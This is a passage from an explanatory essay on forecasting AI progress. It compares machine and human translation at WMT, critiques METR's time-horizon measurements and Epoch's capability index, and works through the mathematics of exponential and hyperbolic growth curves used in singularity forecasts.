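WMT has since become the best public record of how machines compare with people at translation, because its organisers have human translations rated alongside the systems' output. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) cite Toral's work as one of their reasons for using only texts that originated in the source language.

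Human translators' lead over machines has shrunk quickly. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews the WMT campaigns in which annotators marked and classified every error. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs. The exception was Chinese to English, Microsoft's earlier task, where the human translation ranked 12th of 16 in 2023. In 2024, human translations ranked first in none of the three pairs. They came second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese, eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, and sixth and ninth of 19 from English to German, which had two human translations.

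But Kim and colleagues report that between 19% and 87% of the passages in these human translations contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. The human who came 12th in 2023 had errors in 87% of passages. A machine that ranks above a careless translation is not necessarily as good as the best translators, who set the threshold in Translated's forecast.

In 2025 the WMT organisers chose harder texts, and human translators did somewhat better. For six of 15 language pairs, human translations were in the top group, meaning no system was reliably better. Their ranking varied widely by language.

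| Group in which the human translation finished, 2025 | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| First | English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese |
| Second | English to Chinese and Ukrainian; Czech to German and Ukrainian |
| Third | English to Czech and Russian |
| Fourth | English to Serbian |

The human translation was alone at the top for both Icelandic and Japanese. For Icelandic, it scored 20 points out of 100 higher than the best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Icelandic has relatively little text to learn from, but Japanese has plenty, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Different agencies translated for different languages, and Kocmi and colleagues warn that quality may have varied between them, so some of the variation in the table may come from the translators.

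Speech was the hardest kind of text for the 2025 translation systems and literature the easiest. The English literary text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site. The organisers selected the news, speech and social media texts for difficulty, using a program that predicts how badly a text will be translated, but they had too little literature to do the same. The systems worked from automatic transcripts of the speech, which contained mistakes. For the Czech recordings, the human translators first corrected the transcripts using the videos, so the comparison between humans and systems partly reflected the humans' better source text.

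People lead again in the 2026 ratings, at least in the six language pairs that included a human translation. *In the Blind* (2026) reanalyses the ratings and ranks human translation from scratch first among 44 entries. Human post-editing ranks eighth, behind six competing systems, if every passage counts equally, but second if every document does. The rankings differ because each spoken recording was a single passage, while a software document could contribute as many as 37, so the two averages give very different weights to speech. A forecaster could therefore choose whichever average suited the forecast, and report either that several machines beat human post-editing or that none does.

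The result can also depend on whether a machine or a person does the judging. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that ranked the post-edited translations best and the human translations from scratch in the middle, although human raters had ranked the from-scratch translations first.

In the 2026 contest, machines came close to human translators on some written material but were further behind on speech. *In the Blind* describes an entry that used automatic quality scores to choose among the outputs of several models. Raters could not separate it from human translation from scratch on software texts, or from human post-editing on news. On speech it was 14 points behind the translators who worked from scratch. That figure overstates how far behind the best machines were, because the automatic scores often picked a poor candidate.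 Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 79 on speech across all the languages, against 83 for the human translators on a smaller set of recordings. This comparison is rough because the passages differed, but a gap of about four points is more plausible than one of 14.

Gemini scored 89 on text-only documents and 75 on those that came with video or screenshots. Bar-Hillel might have seen this as support for his view, since Gemini did worse where the meaning may depend on a situation outside the text. But bad transcripts and informal language could also produce this gap.

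Tom Kocmi, a WMT organiser, told Slator's podcast that claims of human parity are unreliable and that human evaluation needs better design. Results since 2018 support this. The best machines now translate many texts at least as well as a professional agency, but whether they have reached "the human level" depends on the language, the text, the translator and how scores are averaged.

The results also test the linking assumption, that matching people at translation amounts to matching them at everything. In 2024, the best machine outranked every human translation from English to German and from English to Spanish, and Translated's data includes both language pairs. Those rankings counted errors, not editing time, so they don't fulfil the firm's forecast. But if the linking assumption were true, there should have been some sign in 2024 of machines matching people at everything.

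### What one skill predicts about the others

A more modest version of the argument fits today's AI better. Deep Blue was built for chess, but the leading translation systems of 2026 are general-purpose language models that also write software and answer questions about medicine. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in schoolchildren's marks and inferred a general factor in human intelligence.

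A good translation score is some evidence of a model's other abilities. If one general-purpose model translates much better than another, it probably also writes better code. Translated was also right to connect progress in translation with progress in AI generally, because the first contributed to the second. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation.

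The correlation exists, however, because larger models trained with more computing power on more text usually improve at everything at once. It can break if a developer improves translation in some other way. The developers of Algharb, one of the 2025 entries that Kocmi and colleagues list, took a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained it further for translation. Algharb ranked first from English to Chinese, where a translation agency's human translation finished in the second group. Algharb could probably do other things too, given the model it started from, but beating the agency at translation doesn't show that it matched people at everything.

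A model can do well at one skill and badly at another that seems inseparable from it. The translation company RWS tested 70 models in 30 languages and reported the results in *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best overall at translating sentences from English into another language and back, but it did worse than random guessing at judging whether Fijian sentences were grammatical. RWS sells help with such problems, and it chose sentences meant to mislead, which can push a score below chance even if the model has some ability in the language. The release also doesn't give GPT-5.5's translation score for Fijian alone. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a particular skill from an overall score. Inferring skill at AI research from a translation score is riskier still, because AI research is much less closely related to translation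 than grammar is.

A correlation between skills across models also can't be used to date the singularity. If translation skill and skill at AI research have a correlation of 0.8 across current models, then a model two standard deviations above average at translation will, on the usual linear estimate, be about 1.6 above average at research. This prediction is useful, but it only compares the model with other models. The correlation could be 0.8 whether the average model is hopeless at designing its successor or nearly good enough. In the first case, even a model far above average may be hopeless too, while in the second, a slightly better one may succeed.

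To predict when recursive self-improvement will happen from a translation trend, a forecaster would need to know how much research ability goes with each level of translation, and how much research ability is enough. Human-level translation does not provide either number. There is no reason to expect AI to become able to run a research programme just when its translations become as quick to check as a colleague's. It could reach that point years later or, just as easily, earlier.

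A forecaster could try to estimate the missing numbers by recording both the translation score and the research-task success of each new generation of models, but it would be simpler and considerably safer to extend the trend in research tasks directly. Translation scores would also become less informative as the forecast approached its threshold, because a translation test can barely distinguish between systems that make almost no mistakes, even if they differ enormously in their ability to do research.

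## What do the time horizon and capability indexes measure?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, tracks work much closer to AI research than translation is. It measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes another widely used trend, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. On an ordinary chart, the time horizon curves steeply upwards, while the ECI rises in nearly a straight line. Much of this difference comes from the scales on the two vertical axes, but someone who sees only the time horizon may conclude that the singularity is close, and someone who sees only the ECI may expect steady improvement.

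### From timed humans to a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the length of the task. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. For tasks that nobody completed, or that METR asked nobody to try, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

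Each AI model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person up to half a minute, 157 are longer tasks from the HCAST collection, and 5 are AI research problems from the RE-Bench collection.

METR fits a curve to each model's results. In a March note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula, which with slightly different letters is:

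P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The task's length is *t*, the model's time horizon is *h*, and the slope α sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR chooses the *h* and α that make the model's record of passes and failures most likely.

For a task of length *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives σ(0), which is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The formula gives 80% when α(log *h* − log *t*) equals the natural logarithm of 4, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/α). METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply an *h* of about 12 hours and an α of about 0.6. Since 4^(1/0.6) is about 10, this model's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. With the same *h* and an α of 1.2, it would be about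 3.8 hours.

A time horizon is measured in the time tasks take people. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for 12 hours. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it does not have an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

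### How fast is the horizon growing?

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised its task suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, and compared the trends before and after (METR, 2026).

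| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old values for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns cover overlapping sets of models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the original 33. Among those 14, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. METR attributes most of this to its changes to the tasks, which it selected without a rigid rule. It considers the new suite better overall but accepts that the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

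The forum post *METR Time Horizons* summarized the revision as growth of about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times a year before 2024. METR's revised doubling times imply growth of about 7 times a year measured from 2023 and about 17 times a year measured from 2024, so the estimated rate depends heavily on the starting year.

The error ranges have grown along with the horizons. The ranges in the table below are 95% confidence intervals, and all the values except the last come from the January revision.

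| Model | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

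METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the upper limit of its abilities, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest tasks in the suite. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Long tasks take a lot of work to time. The existing human timings took several researcher-years, according to a reply to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

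METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and presented results for tasks relevant to AI research. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from The Information, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

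The November update also tested judgement, which the older suite hardly touched. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. These results matter for forecasting recursive self-improvement because research includes choosing what to investigate, and a program can't easily mark that choice as a pass or a failure.

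### What the error range does to a date

Some forecasters use a working month, about 167 hours, as the threshold for a major change. The range for Opus 4.6 shows how much measurement error alone can shift the forecast date for reaching that threshold. The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of 167 hours to the current horizon. This example assumes that each doubling takes four months.

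| Opus 4.6's true horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Wait | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 months | July 2026 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 20 months | October 2027 |

The dates are 15 months apart even though every row uses the same metric, growth rate and threshold. A thirteen-fold uncertainty in the horizon would ruin a linear forecast, but on an exponential trend it shifts the date by less than four doubling times.

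The November result narrows this range somewhat. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 12-hour horizon in February reaches 40 hours, or one working week, in about September. A 5-hour horizon would not reach 40 hours until February 2027, and a 66-hour horizon was already longer than that in February. A horizon of about a week in the autumn therefore fits the central estimate best, although METR measured it with different tasks, and that change could have shifted the scale, as a change of tasks did in January.

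Statistical choices also move the estimate. On 3 March METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In its note later that month it tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the horizons by up to 35%. In one of the note's checks, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR had no tasks over 30 hours that could have pulled the far end of the curve down. The 80% horizon almost doubled in the same check, so whether the model appeared to improve or decline depended on which horizon a forecaster used.

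### Nathan Witkin's case against the graph

The harshest published criticism, Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, argues that the data on how long humans take to complete the tasks are so poor that nobody can draw a meaningful conclusion from the trend. The original paper used 286 successful human attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. METR found most of the participants through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more. It also offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus, and Witkin thinks most people would still have earned more by working slowly.

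METR did not comment on the article before it appeared, but its other publications address most of these points. It agrees that its times are probably too long for an expert, because the people it timed were new to each problem. On issues from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than those people. METR therefore recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer 2 hours.

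If the human completion time for every task is too long by the same factor, correcting the error delays the forecast without changing the doubling time. Correcting for a factor of 5 adds 2.3 doublings, or about 9 months at a four-month doubling time, and a factor of 18 adds about 17 months. These delays are large for a forecast of a specific month but small for a claim that AI will do week-long or month-long tasks within a decade, which is roughly the original paper's prediction.

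Witkin replies that the factor probably isn't the same for every task. Specialists may save little time on a one-minute task but a great deal on a long one. Suppose the time estimates for the 1-minute tasks are right, but the 16-hour tasks would take a suitable expert 4 hours. The distance between them shrinks from 9.9 doublings to 7.9, so a measured doubling time of four months should be five. This is the part of Witkin's argument that could change the trend, and METR's data don't rule it out.

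Witkin is also right that METR's error ranges leave out uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. METR calculates the ranges by repeatedly resampling tasks and AI attempts, but it treats each task's length as exact. METR's March note says that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. In noisy data, the longest task lengths are likely to be overestimates. METR's calculation, which is very uncertain, is that correcting for this could lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%.

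On 29 November, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the missing uncertainty to the calculation. This widened the ranges by 14%, although Witkin had expected the missing uncertainty to be enormous. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised horizons by 28% to 47%, so not every flaw makes AI look better than it is.

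Whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people remained untested. If it did, long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the real horizon would be growing faster than the measured one. This would be the opposite of the bias Witkin suspects.

Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. The solutions were public for 11 of them, so a model could have memorised the answers. For another 10, the tasks were public but the solutions were not. METR tested a version of this worry by recalculating horizons without the tasks whose statements and solutions are both public. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, and some rose. But Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because the recalculation removed the five RE-Bench problems, on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and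 METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, but removing five tasks was enough to lower the leading model's horizon by about 40%.

### Do tidy software tasks represent other work?

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. They rarely punish a single mistake, and none requires dealing with other people. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for "messiness", the features that make real work harder. Witkin points out that no model at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Writing for METR (2026) in January, Kwa complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

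METR's main defence is a July 2025 comparison that extended the method to other fields, such as mathematics, computer use and self-driving. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed widely between fields. METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The comparison is good evidence that exponential growth is not peculiar to METR's own task suite. It also means that a model has no single time horizon, so the date when models reach a threshold such as a working month depends on the kind of work. Time horizons therefore can't give one date for machines matching people at everything, and neither can the translation firm's measure, which puts the singularity at a different date for each language.

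Most of these other fields also rely on tests with clear answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how AI performs on messy work. Records from inside companies suggest a large difference between performance on tests and at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed at 46% of its own research tasks that take people two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work.

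Gary Marcus also observed, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. He was responding to alarm over the Mythos result in May, and he wanted figures for 95% or 99%. METR answers that to measure those it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could then ruin the estimate. It also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, which it takes as a reason to expect the same at 99%. That is plausible but untested, and the 80% horizon is only a fifth to a tenth as long as the 50% horizon.

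### How the ECI combines many tests

No single benchmark can follow AI for long, because old models score near zero on hard tests and new ones score near 100% on easy tests. Epoch's index joins the tests together. It uses this formula for each model's score on each benchmark:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below, so the two models are 3 units apart.

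Epoch knows only the scores, so it estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit them. Most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. The method can still compare two models with no benchmark in common if other models connect them through shared benchmarks, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, puts the data at about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, which is sparse compared with human intelligence tests, where thousands of people may answer each question.

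The index can summarise so many tests because models' scores share a common factor, as Ruan and colleagues found. Its units, however, are arbitrary. Epoch's first version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, and the current one gives it 150. An ECI of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 50% more capable than one with 100, and no score naturally corresponds to human ability.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which can include unreleased models. METR used the AECI to estimate how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, but cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

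### Why one chart explodes and the other doesn't

The ECI and the time horizon can give very different impressions of the same model. When people feared in May that Mythos had broken METR's time horizon chart, Marcus pointed out that Mythos was not far off the ECI trend. Gregory Lewis explained in August why such differences are mostly an illusion.

His argument starts from the two formulas. If *C* stands for log *h* and *D* for log *t*, Epoch's formula becomes METR's, except that the slope varies by benchmark in the ECI and by model in the time horizon. The ECI therefore corresponds to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which METR's familiar chart converts back into hours.

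Lewis found that a model's time horizon doubles with roughly every 6 percentage points it gains in the share of METR's tasks it passes. Four hypothetical models, released a year apart, illustrate this relationship.

| Year | Tasks passed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 2 | 56% | 2 hours |
| 3 | 62% | 4 hours |
| 4 | 68% | 8 hours |

Charts of the middle and right-hand columns show the same four models, but the first is a straight line and the second curves upwards more and more steeply.

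Determining which chart shows the true speed of progress would require an interval scale of capability, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that neither AI measure is an interval scale.

Lewis tests the time horizon by assuming that each extra minute represents the same amount of capability. After METR's March correction, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. On that assumption, the 426-minute gain was a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair, since the value for Opus 4.6 was above the trend and very uncertain. But any exponential eventually produces such comparisons. The horizon also more than doubled from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, where the measurements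 were better, so that gain too was larger than all the progress before it.

Lewis suggests that the time horizon grows exponentially because of how human working times increase with difficulty. People need much more time as a task gets harder for them, so that, roughly, time = 10^(difficulty − ability). Someone who knows the multiplication tables answers in a second, but might need weeks with textbooks for one question from a doctoral exam. If an AI's ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can do with a 50% success rate both rise by a constant amount each year, the human time for those tasks multiplies by the same factor each year. Steady improvement in the AI then becomes exponential growth in the horizon because METR measures difficulty in human hours. The large gap between the working times of METR's contractors and its own engineers supports this view, since it shows that a task's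 length depends on who does it.

There is still a good case for using hours, which have a clear meaning, though they don't convert directly into economic value. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a machine that can take over tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much, whatever has happened to its "ability". Lewis thinks this connection is too loose. While horizons rose from about 1 hour to 5 in 2025 and early 2026, METR's studies of programmers found that AI's effect on their speed ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

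There is no better reason to treat the ECI's units as equal. The distances between models depend on σ, an S-shaped curve that Epoch chose by convention, and other S-shaped curves can fit the benchmark scores just as well but give different distances. Epoch also assumes that all benchmarks follow the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. If they don't, we can tell from the data which of two models is better, but not by how much. Lewis concedes that changing the curve would mostly affect fine details, because the models' scores are spread fairly evenly.

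This affects some forecasts more than others. The date when a model first completes 167-hour tasks half the time doesn't depend on whether the chart shows hours or their logarithms. Forecasting that date by extending the trend requires only that one of the two charts keep its present shape. But a claim that AI is accelerating, or improving twice as fast as before, compares the sizes of steps at different points on the scale. On a different scale, the same progress can look steady or even appear to slow down.

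### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Both measures show faster progress from about 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch interprets a change in the ECI's trend as a real change in how fast AI is improving. According to Lewis, Epoch treats the index as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are, but concedes that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Epoch also checked for the acceleration in three other measures, and found it in a group of mathematics tests and in time horizons, but not in a benchmark called WeirdML.

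Lewis offers another explanation. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, and most tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the new models were best at. An index built from these tests gives extra weight to the models' strengths. Suppose AI first improves by 10 points a year in both reasoning and general knowledge, then by 15 in reasoning and 5 in knowledge. An index that weights the two equally rises by 10 points a year throughout. If new tests raise the weight of reasoning to 80% in the second period, the index rises by 13 points a year instead, and progress seems to have sped up by 30%.

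The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply, with slopes that average about 1.5 times those of the older ones, which fits Lewis's account. He finds a similar divide in METR's suite, where the shortest quarter of the tasks are single steps and most of the rest are HCAST tasks made of many steps. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task 12% of the time. A small increase in the per-step rate, to 95%, triples the completion rate to 36%. The trend in METR's data turns upwards at about the point where models had mastered the single-step tasks and began to complete longer ones.

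Lewis calls his own evidence far from conclusive, and reasoning models may well have brought a real acceleration. His argument mainly weakens the agreement between Epoch's index and METR's horizon as evidence of that acceleration, since the two could also agree because both moved to multi-step reasoning tests at about the same time. WeirdML, the one check that did not show the acceleration, has a gentler slope, as his explanation would predict, but it is only one benchmark. A fairer test would run models from before and after 2024 on a fixed set of tasks with similar slopes, hard enough that no model came near a perfect score.

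### Could perplexity do better?

In late November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which requires no human timings or benchmark questions. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The idea of using perplexity came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

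To calculate a model's perplexity, a tester gives it a text piece by piece and records the probability *p* it assigned to each correct next piece. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln *p*. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower number. The result is precise, and nobody has to decide which tasks to include or how long they take.

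Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Such training can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a company close to a perplexity limit could keep improving its models while their measured perplexity stayed the same.

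A developer could game the measure simply by making a model less confident. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 80%, its perplexity on that word is 1.25. Flattening the probabilities so that the word gets 50% would raise the perplexity to 2, but the model would still rank that word first and could give the same answers as before. To be sure of detecting the change, testers would need access to the model itself.

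Lewis's objection also applies to perplexity. He compares a model's prediction error to a person's reaction time, which has exact units and is somewhat related to intelligence, though reacting twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as clever. Human level is also an awkward threshold on this scale. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than people did, so a forecast based on human parity in perplexity would have placed the event years before any model could do a day's work.

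## How far does the date depend on the curve?

The choice of curve determined whether translators' editing times predicted that machines would reach the human level in about 2027 or never. The choice matters even more in forecasts of the singularity, because some curves rise to infinity on a particular day and others never do. Anyone who picks a curve that rises to infinity on a particular day has already assumed that such a day exists, and the data only help to estimate when it falls.

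### Which curves reach infinity?

Four families of curve cover most forecasts. They differ in how the percentage growth changes as the quantity *x* gets larger.

| Curve | Formula | Percentage growth | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *x* = *a* + *bt* | Falls | No ceiling, but finite on every date |
| Exponential | *x* = *a* × 2^(*t*/*T*) | Stays constant | No ceiling, but finite on every date |
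| S-shaped (logistic) | *x* = *L*/(1 + e^(−*c*(*t* − *m*))) | Nearly constant at first, then falls to zero | Levels off at the ceiling *L* |
| Hyperbolic | *x* = *K*/(*D* − *t*) | Rises | Infinite on the date *D* |

Savings at a fixed interest rate grow exponentially. Each doubling takes the same time, so the balance never becomes infinite. Growth is hyperbolic if the interest rate rises in proportion to the balance. Suppose a bank pays 10% a year on one million, 20% on two million and so on, adding the interest continuously. Starting from one million, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and the balance becomes infinite after 10 years. Good's intelligence explosion has this form if each machine's skill at improving machines rises in proportion to its intelligence.

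No real balance becomes infinite, so its growth must depart from the curve before the date *D*.

S-shaped curves cause the opposite problem, because they look exponential until quite late. A logistic curve at 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it followed at the start, and at half its ceiling it is 50% below. If measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, as the largest time horizons can, a forecaster may not notice a ceiling until the series is about halfway to it.

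### When each doubling is faster than the last

Many AI forecasts use a curve whose doubling time shrinks by a fixed percentage. Suppose the first doubling takes a time *T*, and each later doubling takes a fraction *r* of the time that the one before it took. The first *n* doublings together take

*S* = *T* + *Tr* + *Tr*² + … + *Tr*^(*n*−1).

Multiplying everything by *r* gives nearly the same sum, so subtracting *rS* from *S* leaves only *T* − *Tr*^*n*. Therefore

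*S* = *T*(1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*).

If *r* is less than 1, *r*^*n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so even infinitely many doublings finish within *T*/(1 − *r*). With *T* = 6 months and *r* = 0.9, that limit is 60 months, or five years.

The result does not depend on the starting level. Given the same *T* and *r*, an AI with a time horizon of one second and one with a horizon of one year would both reach an infinite horizon in five years. *T* can come from measurements, but *r* is usually a guess, and small changes to it move the date by decades. The next table keeps *T* at 6 months and also shows the time to a more modest goal, the 11 doublings from a one-hour horizon to a working year of about 2,000 hours.

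| *r* | From 1 hour to a working year | To infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.3 years | Never |
| 1 | 5.5 years | Never |
| 0.99 | 5.2 years | 50 years |
| 0.95 | 4.3 years | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 3.4 years | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |

Changing *r* from 0.99 to 0.9 moves the forecast date for year-long tasks by less than two years, but it moves the date when the curve reaches infinity by 45 years. Past data can barely distinguish between such values of *r*. The fifth doubling takes 4% less time than the first if *r* is 0.99 and 19% less if it is 0.95, but that difference is smaller than METR's range for the doubling time since 2023, which is 107 to 161 days.

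### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The most famous forecast of this kind concerned people. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Animals that compete for food usually multiply more slowly as they become more crowded, which produces an S-shaped curve. The three argued that humans may be different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could master its environment better and grow faster. They assumed that the growth rate rises with a power of the population, and the fit gave a power close to 1. The resulting formula for the population *N* in year *t* is

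*N* = 179 billion/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

The curve typically deviated from the 24 estimates by about 7%. On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the population becomes infinite, so the doublings get faster. The population becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026, and would have been Heinz von Foerster's 115th birthday. The fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so naming the day was a joke, but Science News used it in a 1960 headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*.

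Von Foerster and colleagues defended the forecast by saying that it extended the record by only 4%. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, and Napoleon to within 30. But the 4% is misleading because it measures the extension in years rather than in population growth. Their formula has the population doubling about five times between the year 0 and 1958, then infinitely many times in the next 68 years.

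| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.0% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% |

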